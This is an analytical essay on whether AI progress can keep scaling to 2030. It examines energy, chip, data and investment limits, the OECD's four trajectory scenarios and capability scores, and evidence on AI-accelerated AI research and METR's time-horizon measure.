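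The report also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median expert expected training and running AI systems to take 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. At the 2023 level of generation, that is an average of 35 GW. A training run using 26% of it would get about 9 GW, in line with the other estimates. All these estimates depend on the 26% share, which assumes that the leading company puts 80% of its AI power into the run. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, AI's power demand is currently split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the leading company put only a third of its power into the run, the run would get less than 4 GW of the 35 GW. A developer that wants the largest possible run may therefore have to turn away paying customers for several months.

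The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, has newer figures. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency also expects 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI.

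These numbers allow a rough update of the 2024 calculation. Three-quarters of 120 GW is 90 GW. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI also assumes, new US capacity for AI comes to 45 GW, and 26% of that is about 12 GW. So the report's 10 GW looks attainable, and the total power supply looks somewhat better than it did in 2024.

The power will be spread across many sites, though. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency counted 93 large AI sites under construction, which will need about 50 GW in total. That is around 540 MW each, so a 10 GW run would occupy 19 sites of average size. The largest runs will therefore probably depend on training across sites, which was an option in the 2024 study.

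O'Sullivan notes that a data centre takes two or three years to build, but the high-voltage line or new substation needed to connect it takes about twice as long. In several major markets, the announced data centres would draw more power than the local grid's entire peak demand. Some US developers are installing gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a connection. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA estimate that such plants could supply data centres with 15–27 GW worldwide by 2030, enough for one or two 10 GW runs if a single developer got all of it. But turbines are also scarce, since turbine orders for data centres rose by 70% in 2025.

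Spending more money can't do much to shorten these delays. Epoch AI estimated that power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power stations. But it can't easily shorten the wait for a grid connection (about five years in the United States) or a transmission line (about ten). Perhaps the best evidence that the delays are already limiting growth comes from the IEA's outlook. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. Even so, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) left the central outlook for 2030 close to the previous year's, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

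### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16 million H100 chips for six months, if each ran at 40% of its top speed. If the largest developer got a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to make the equivalent of 80–100 million H100s. Nvidia was on course to ship up to 2 million in 2024.

Epoch AI traced the supply chain and found that the main limits on production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Silicon was not a constraint, because those 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Memory and packaging capacity were both growing by between 30% and 100% a year, and the researchers assumed that the number of AI processors would grow at the same pace. After accounting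 for faster processors in each generation, they arrived at a central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run.

Bengio and colleagues summarise the study as finding that chip production would allow 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, against the 10,000 times that the trend requires. This overstates the margin, because the study's central estimate is about 45,000 times, with a range of 5,000 to 250,000. The report does not mention the low end, which is half of what the trend requires.

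The report also notes that a chip factory takes three to five years to build. One started in December 2026 will therefore open between late 2029 and late 2031, so the chip supply for 2030 depends mostly on factories that already exist or are under construction.

So far, production has kept up with the study's assumptions. If the number of processors grows by 30–100% a year and their speed by 44% a year, new computing capacity grows between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s. At the start of 2024, the world's entire stock of AI chips was equivalent to between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100s.

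Memory and advanced packaging are still scarce, however. The IEA lists both among the bottlenecks for data centres in 2026, along with turbines, transformers and grid connections. Demand from users, which takes up chips that could otherwise be used for training, is also catching up with supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

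Growth is also limited by the share of the world's chips that the largest training run can use. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows four- or fivefold, that share rises every year. According to Epoch AI, it was about 2.5% in September 2025 while a run was in progress. The 2024 study's central estimate of the share available to the largest run is 26%. The run would reach that share after about five years of fourfold growth, or less than three and a half years of fivefold growth. Reaching 40%, the top of the study's range, would take less than a year more in either case. After that, the largest run could grow faster than the world's stock of chips only if it also took longer.

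Bengio and colleagues write that companies can sustain growth in the near term by capturing large fractions of the chip stock, and cite the study's estimate that one company may own 10–40% of it. But a company that has raised its share about tenfold, from 2.5% to 26%, can't do so again. Most developers are also far from such a share. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, an average of 7–10% each. Google, which designs its own chips, had the biggest stock in the 2024 study.

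### Data

Under a standard rule of thumb, developers get the most from their compute when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. With the formula from the previous section (compute ≈ 6 × N × D), the required compute then grows with the square of the data:

training compute ≈ 0.3 × D²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore needs about 800 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion if private data are included. Five hundred trillion tokens would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what the trend requires, so web text alone is probably not enough.

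Much of that text isn't worth training on, either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and write that developers have nearly used it all. By the formula, 10 trillion tokens would support a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's. The largest runs have since gone well beyond that and models have continued to improve, so the limit on good text is evidently a soft one. Developers can reuse the same text several times, accept worse text, or use other kinds of data.

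Images and video are the obvious sources of more training data. The 2024 study counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet, and converted each image or second into 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. The conversion rate is little better than a guess, with a plausible range from 2 to 290. The International AI Safety Report estimates that video alone would supply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, which would mean 100 to 1,000 tokens per second. These totals are a poor guide to how much a model can learn because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph of text, and developers still lack good methods for extracting it. It is also unclear whether training on more video makes a model better at law or mathematics.

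Models can also produce training data. This *synthetic data* works best where a machine can check it. For example, a model writes many solutions to a programming problem, a test program discards the ones that fail, and the rest go into the next model's training set. Epoch AI estimated that making a full training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the compute needed would delay a developer by only half a year.

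Synthetic data can lead to *model collapse* in areas where nobody can check the answers reliably, such as creative writing or strategic planning. A model trained on another model's output picks up that model's mistakes and adds its own, so errors build up over the generations. One possible remedy is to train separate models as checkers, since it is often easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it. Bengio and colleagues call this approach largely theoretical. If the checkers are imperfect, extra compute eventually stops improving the data.

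The study's estimate of the data ceiling spans more than three orders of magnitude, by far the widest range of the four, even though it leaves out synthetic data. Developers have since begun to rely on synthetic data for reasoning training. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030 but data in general would not. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* is less optimistic. It estimates that natural text will run out around 2029 and cites signs that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. If so, synthetic data would give developers more tokens without teaching the models much that is new.

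### Could energy or data cause a plateau?

Bengio and colleagues seem inconsistent about energy. In the executive summary, they name bottlenecks in data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown or plateau before 2030, but in the technical supplement they write that energy bottlenecks will likely not prevent compute scaling before the end of the decade.

The statements are technically compatible, since something unlikely can still be plausible. But that doesn't help a government decide how seriously to take an energy bottleneck, and the report attaches no number to "likely".

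Scarce power could slow the growth of compute without stopping it. The low end of the power ceiling is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI's model gives only about a one-in-ten chance that power will be scarcer than that. A run of that size would be 100 to 200 times as large as the largest runs of 2025, which means growth of 2.5- to 2.9-fold a year, well below the trend. The 125-fold growth in the report's summary would require a run of about this size, so it would be possible even under this pessimistic estimate of power, while the 3,000-fold figure would not.

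Grid delays have a similar effect. If every large site opens a year late, the largest training run of 2030 would use only the compute that the trend projected for 2029, a quarter of the 2030 projection. Developers would lose time, but algorithms would presumably keep improving meanwhile. The supplement could therefore say that energy will probably not stop compute from growing but may well slow it, and the executive summary could drop energy as an example of what might cause a plateau.

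Data are a better candidate for a bottleneck. A power shortage limits how much compute a developer can use, whereas a shortage of good data limits how much that compute improves the models. Training runs could keep growing on schedule, with ever more repeated text and unchecked synthetic data, while the models barely improved. The four ceilings would not show this, since they measure only the size of a run. The supplement is also more cautious about data. It describes ways to get more, with their drawbacks, but never concludes that data will not be a bottleneck.

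### Money

The report expresses the most uncertainty about investment. Bengio and colleagues write that chip production is unlikely to prevent further growth before 2030 "if investment is sustained", but that it is unknown whether it will be. They call this a major reason why future capabilities are uncertain.

They put the compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million and for the next generation at $1–10 billion. We can extend this to 2030. If training compute grows fourfold a year and chips deliver twice as much compute per dollar every two years (about 1.4-fold a year), the cost of the largest run grows by 4 / 1.4, or roughly 2.8-fold a year. After five years:

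$500 million × 2.8⁵ ≈ $86 billion

That covers one run, not the experiments that precede it. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI found that spending on training runs had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the cost to $49 billion. The report's fivefold growth in compute implies that costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, to about $276 billion.

The $86 billion figure may be too high. Epoch AI expects the hardware for the largest run of 2030 to cost about $200 billion, but puts the cost of developing an individual model in the billions, because a company can reuse the chips for other models and for its customers. If a $200 billion cluster lasts four years, a four-month run uses up about $17 billion of its value. Someone still has to raise the $200 billion up front, which is close to 1% of US GDP.

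At the time of the report, companies had announced investment plans on this scale, including $65 billion from Meta and $500 billion from OpenAI. But Bengio and colleagues describe the investments as a bet on uncertain returns, since consumers' trust in AI is low on average and many businesses are struggling to adopt it. If revenue disappoints, they write, companies may cut back sharply.

The five largest technology companies were due to raise their capital spending by another 75% in 2026, according to Modern Power Systems. The IEA notes that they now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. In its November outlook, the agency expects about $4 trillion of spending on data centres by 2030, according to Morales.

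According to the 2024 study, a new generation of models that earned more than $20 billion within a year of release would convince investors to continue. Anthropic came close in three months. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still be almost fivefold a year. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI had assumed that revenue would triple each year, which it thought would take AI companies' revenues past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

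Costs are growing about as fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Computing took about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. At that rate, its computing costs close to $40 billion a year, nearly half the cost of the single 2030 run in the example above.

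The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic will take in that much in about two and a half years if revenue triples each year, but it can't pay if revenue stops growing. These commitments make continued investment more likely because they are harder to drop than announced plans, though they also mean that a disappointing year would do more damage. Suppliers are already building factories and power plants based on these commitments.

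*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The report's own position is close to this but gives no date. Revenue figures from 2026 make such a success more plausible than when the report came out, but they cover only a few quarters, and revenue would have to keep up with the cost of a training run, which multiplies by 2.8 every year.

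The supply of power and chips also depends on investment. Turbines, memory plants and substations for 2030 need buyers in 2026 and 2027, and the IEA warns that the pace of data-centre growth is sensitive to market sentiment. If investors lost confidence for two years, funding could recover within months of their return, but the power and chips would still arrive two years late.

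## How were the four paths built?

Hobbs and colleagues built the four paths by judgement in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They drew on published research, interviews and planning exercises, and used numerical trends to make the paths more concrete. A two-year pause in investment, for example, might lead to the path called "progress slows" or, if algorithms also stopped improving, to "progress stalls", and the paper has no equation for deciding between them.

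### Method and interviews

The working paper uses information up to October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research on AI progress, interviewed nine experts, and applied methods from strategic foresight, a set of techniques for planning under deep uncertainty. These included horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change), driver mapping (working out which forces push a trend and how they interact) and technology roadmapping (laying out the steps between today's technology and a future one). They also extended trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but describe this as a supplement. They revised the scenarios after the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed them.

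The annexes cover the interviews, the trends and the extrapolations, but not the foresight exercises. Readers therefore can't retrace how the driver mapping led to these four paths rather than, say, three or six.

Hobbs and colleagues chose the nine interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. They asked each one eight questions, including what peak performance to expect by 2030, what the best systems would still be unable to do, and whether different abilities would improve together. Most of the nine work at universities. None works for a company that develops frontier models, and none is an economist or an energy specialist, although investment and electric power are among the main reasons the paths differ.

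Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of the nine interviewees. Six others (Álvaro Soto, Fredrik Heintz, Gopal Ramchurn, Nick Jennings, Stuart Russell and Susan Leavy) are listed in the report as Senior Advisers. Jonas Sandbrink works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, is the only interviewee without an obvious tie to the report. At least five people from the report's writing team and secretariat also gave input to the working paper.

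Both documents acknowledge the collaboration, and the OECD's expert group and several national delegations also commented. Hobbs and colleagues write that the experts' views aligned with their own assessment, but those experts are mostly the report's leadership. Interviews with company researchers, investors and grid planners would have been a better test.

### The four paths and their causes

If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 are roughly those of 2025 with better interfaces. They can do some university-level mathematics, but they keep notes instead of forming real memories, lose track of long tasks, and can't join group conversations smoothly. Robots can do only simple tasks in tightly controlled settings, and need extensive special training and testing before they can work in more complex ones. Companies still find new uses for these systems, so the industry doesn't necessarily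 stall too.

Progress stalls on this path because existing methods reach fundamental limits, developers can't get more compute or data, or investors withdraw, and no new invention makes up for it. The historical analogue is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so the plateau was partly economic. If anything, this strengthens the analogy, because AI could also stall at a point where further progress is possible but too expensive.

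If progress slows, AI systems in 2030 reason at a researcher's level about well-structured problems in mathematics and science, and make things up only occasionally. They remember key facts about a user but still struggle to learn new skills after release, so companies have to train them further for particular jobs. Robots do more complex work in laboratories and warehouses but rarely outside them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this path to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers found many between the 1940s and the 1960s, then fewer as their methods ran out of easy targets. Deep learning would mature in the same way. Larger models and more reasoning training would still help, but less than developers had hoped, so investors would be less willing to fund further increases.

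If progress continues, AI would change as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. AI systems would approximate learning on the job by using very large working memories, databases of key facts and regular automated retraining. They could manage lasting relationships with several people, and robots would handle some complex tasks outside factories. Compute and data would keep growing without hitting serious limits, and developers would overcome many of the current weaknesses by extending existing methods or finding new ones. This path is analogous to Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, though chipmakers needed far more researchers for the later doublings than for the early ones.

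In the path where progress accelerates, AI systems learn continuously, revise their own strategic goals when circumstances change, and can do almost any professional task that people do on a computer. Bengio and colleagues compare them to human-level remote workers. Robots also improve quickly, but mostly lag behind people except at jobs they were built for. Progress accelerates because scaling continues, researchers make major breakthroughs, and AI systems contribute more and more to developing their successors.

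The analogue for acceleration is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. This is a good precedent for breakthroughs but a poor one for AI that improves AI, because people had to invent each new generation of sequencing machines.

The table condenses what the working paper and the report assume about each input.

| Input | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
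|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Stops growing, or stops helping | Grows more slowly and helps less | Grows at current rates until 2030 | Grows at current rates or faster |
| Algorithms | No invention as important as the transformer | Gradual improvements | Innovations as important as those of the past decade | Major breakthroughs |
| Reasoning training | Gains barely extend beyond mathematics and coding | Gains extend to other fields less well than hoped | Gains extend to other fields reasonably well | Rapid gains continue |
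| Investment | Falls sharply, or stays high without results | Slows because returns disappoint | Continues | Continues or accelerates |
| AI-assisted research | Little or no benefit | Limited benefit | No particular speed-up assumed | Large and growing contribution |

The boundary between stalling and slowing depends on whether any source of progress survives. Hobbs and colleagues list the causes of a stall as alternatives, but a stall would usually require several of them at once. If investment collapsed, for example, researchers would still find some better algorithms. In their arguments against this path, Hobbs and colleagues similarly say that some useful innovations are likely by 2030 and that even disappointing scaling should bring small gains.

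Whether progress slows or continues at its current pace depends mainly on how much developers gain from each increase in compute and reasoning training. Investment also depends on those gains, so the two rows of the table are not independent. Whether progress accelerates depends mostly on breakthroughs and AI-assisted research.

The working paper also lists causes that the table leaves out. Public caution or government policy could stall or slow AI development, "deliberately or unintentionally", and policy could also speed it up. Bengio and colleagues drop these causes from their shorter version of the paths. This is an odd omission in a document for governments, because it makes the paths seem beyond governments' control, when their decisions on chips, power and regulation help determine which one happens.

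### The nine capability indicators

Hobbs and colleagues described the paths in a common format using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which AI researchers, psychologists and other experts had developed to compare AI with human abilities. Each of the nine indicators has five levels, with level 5 equivalent to human performance. The OECD published the indicators in mid-2025 as a trial ("beta") version. The scores for late 2024 come from that publication, and the scores for 2030 come from the working paper.

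| Ability | What it includes | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps, including prediction and explanation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | Producing valuable, new and surprising work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
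| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting varied scenes and conditions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in natural environments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

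Hobbs and colleagues call the 2030 scores hypothetical. The scores are the written descriptions converted into numbers, not results derived from a test or a trend, so they can't serve as separate evidence for the paths.

The scores are also coarse. Social interaction is at level 3 whether progress slows or continues, even though AI systems cope with simple exchanges in the first case and manage lasting relationships with several people in the second. Hobbs and colleagues also label the changes "from 2025", but the starting scores describe AI in late 2024, before a year of rapid progress in reasoning models. If some abilities had already risen a level by the end of 2025, a stall from that point would leave them above the scores in the table.

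In the table, AI systems' levels summed over all nine abilities are 4 higher if progress slows than if it stalls, another 7 higher if it continues, and another 10 higher if it accelerates. The levels may not be equally far apart, so these sums are only a rough guide. But "accelerates" clearly requires much more progress than "continues", because AI has to reach human level in seven abilities at once, which includes a jump of two levels in social interaction.

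Part of this neatness comes from an assumption. In the main paths, the relative rates of progress across abilities stay roughly in line with current trends, so language stays ahead of robotics everywhere. The nine experts expected a similar pattern, with fast progress on well-defined digital tasks and slower progress on physical, creative and open-ended ones. But one ability could easily break away from the rest, and Hobbs and colleagues added two variants of each path to allow for that:

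- **Stalls:** In "AI as a Narrow Tool", problem solving rises to 3 because training works for fields such as coding and theorem proving. In "Simple AI Agents", metacognition rises to 3, so AI systems can do simple computer tasks for a user.
- **Slows:** "Simple Robots" raises both physical abilities to 3. "Socially-Limited AI" keeps social interaction at 2.
- **Continues:** "Forgetful AI" lacks good long-term memory, which lowers knowledge and problem solving to 3 and social interaction to 2. "Digital-Only AI" leaves both physical abilities at 2 and vision at 3.
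- **Accelerates:** "Artificial General Intelligence" raises the physical abilities to 5 as well. "Superintelligence" goes beyond level 5 in all seven other abilities.

Forgetful AI is the most informative variant because it shows how one weakness can spread. An AI system that can't retain what it learns during a project will also solve long problems badly and forget the people it works with. It might do brilliantly in a one-hour test but still be disappointing to work with. Superintelligence is closer to a fifth path because, unlike the other variants, it mainly extends the scale upwards and hardly changes the balance between abilities.

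The variants relax the assumption only a little, since most change one to three scores by a single level. AI could become superhuman in mathematics while its social and physical abilities did not improve, but no variant covers a gap that large. The International AI Safety Report includes neither the scores nor the variants, so someone who reads only the report sees four smooth profiles.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

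The difference between the "continues" and "accelerates" paths depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research. When Hobbs and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from randomised trials of coding assistants, which had conflicting results.

In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to a working paper by Cui and colleagues (2025). *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found instead that AI slowed developers down. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers allowed AI tools for about half of them, chosen at random. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

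Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed, wrongly, that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own speed-up, including those inside AI companies.

Several differences could explain the opposite results. Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks in advance and measured time, whereas a trial that counts completed tasks may show a gain just because developers with AI split the same work into more pieces. The projects in their study were also unusually demanding, with strict standards and an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The developers knew these projects so well that an assistant had little to add, and other studies tend to find larger benefits for less experienced workers.

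The people in the slowdown trial were experienced developers of open-source software with only moderate experience of AI tools, not "experienced AI developers", as Hobbs and colleagues describe them. Neither trial measured AI research, so both are indirect evidence about acceleration.

They are also old, as the slowdown trial used tools from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues' organization, METR, began a follow-up that August and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

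The true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up, and such trials are becoming harder to run because the tools are improving.

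Time saved can also differ from value gained, so METR (2026) asked about value in a survey of 349 technical workers that spring. With AI, a researcher might take minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand. Despite the speed-up, the dashboard may add little to the research if the researcher would never have built it otherwise.

#### From coding to research

Research involves more than writing code. Bengio and colleagues cite a benchmark of AI research engineering on which AI agents did better than humans at two-hour tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour tasks. They add that the benchmark leaves out much of what makes real research slow, such as unclear goals and long waits to learn whether a new algorithm helped.

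Time spent waiting for experiments limits how much AI coding tools can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for running experiments. An AI assistant that makes coding 26% faster saves less than a week, so research speeds up by only 9%. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take six weeks, making research 1.7 times as fast. To speed up research much more, AI would have to reduce the time spent on experiments, for example by choosing better ones.

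*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The score is a *compute multiplier*. For example, a model that needs 10 hours of chip time to match what the best human attempt achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2.

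Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. In the made-up project, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the six weeks of experiments to 2.6 weeks. If coding also took no time, the whole project would go 3.8 times as fast.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The newest models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The evidence for acceleration is also limited because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and 40 chip-hours is far less than a frontier developer's experiments use.

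#### Evidence from inside a developer

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

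If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI assistance would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). This effect on AI research itself is far larger than any effect found in the coding trials.

It is also much less certain. METR's estimates of how much the pace had risen ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The factor was only 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. With that factor and the same 80% share, AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3. The assessment has no randomised comparison, so the 80% is a judgement about what would have happened without AI. Outsiders can't check that judgement because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

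METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

I think this evidence makes "no benefit from AI-assisted research" hard to defend for at least one leading developer. It doesn't yet establish the "accelerates" path, because the pace could double once and then hold steady. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

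Suppose each step of AI progress lets researchers work 20% faster, but the next step takes 10% more work. The time per step then falls by about 8% (1.10 / 1.20), and progress accelerates. If the next step takes 30% more work instead, the time per step rises by about 8%, and progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers faster.

Hobbs and colleagues count this as one of their arguments against acceleration, since the easiest discoveries may run out and shortages of compute or energy could limit experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This finding is meaningful, but it covers one company over a short period when compute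 was still growing fast.

### From inputs to paths

There is no formula for converting effective compute into one of the four paths. Hobbs and colleagues discuss the inputs in words, then judge which abilities would result. Their numerical extrapolations start from past task lengths and do not use compute. Even in these extrapolations, they call the assumption that each doubling of task length comes 10% faster when progress accelerates "relatively arbitrary". If they had estimated that training compute grows threefold a year instead of fourfold, their method would not determine which scores to change.

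Some combinations of inputs therefore don't fit any path. If scarce power holds the growth of training compute to 2.5-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the top of the report's range, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 760,000-fold in five years. The result is the same if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold. The first case belongs under "slows" based on its compute, but under "continues" or "accelerates" based on its algorithms. If effective compute is what matters, both cases should lead to the same abilities in 2030.

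There are still good reasons to rely on judgement. Scaling laws predict a model's error in guessing text, and researchers can partly relate compute to benchmark scores. But no one has measured how much compute it takes to get from level 3 to level 4 in metacognition, so an equation for that would imply more precision than current knowledge supports. Judgement can also include factors that are hard to quantify, such as whether a method for continual learning seems close.

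The drawback is that the working paper gives no way to calculate how much new evidence should change the plausibility of each path. For example, METR's estimate of a doubled pace should presumably make "accelerates" more plausible and "stalls" less so.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of research skill into the AI Futures Model, a set of equations that forecasters use to estimate when superhuman AI will arrive. This moved the median date from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the trend on eight small problems will continue and will hold for frontier research. Anyone who doubts the new date can change those assumptions and rerun the model, whereas updating the OECD's paths would require a new round of expert judgement.

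## What do the four paths mean in hours and days of work?

Annex D of Hobbs and colleagues' *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* comes closest to a calculation. It extends past trends in the time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete at a stated success rate, to mid-2030, with a different rule for each path. In software, these rules give tasks of a little over half a working day if progress stalls, seven working days if it slows, 73 working days if it continues and about 45 working years if it accelerates. The paper's own figures look different because they use 24-hour days and stop at one month.

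### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems that take eight hours each. One of the longer tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

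To find out how long the tasks take, METR had skilled professionals attempt them more than 800 times, for a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.) Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

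Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a success probability of 0.5 when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it gives 0.8.

OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%, which implies that β is about 0.83. It would then have a 39% chance of completing a four-hour task. Bengio and colleagues write that models with a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks, a much steeper drop than this curve implies.

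The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" are the time a person would need for the task. An AI system usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knows which of these groups its work falls into can therefore get more out of the system than the 50% average suggests.

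The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Both the report and the working paper give this as "seven months." The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days) but was four to six times shorter.

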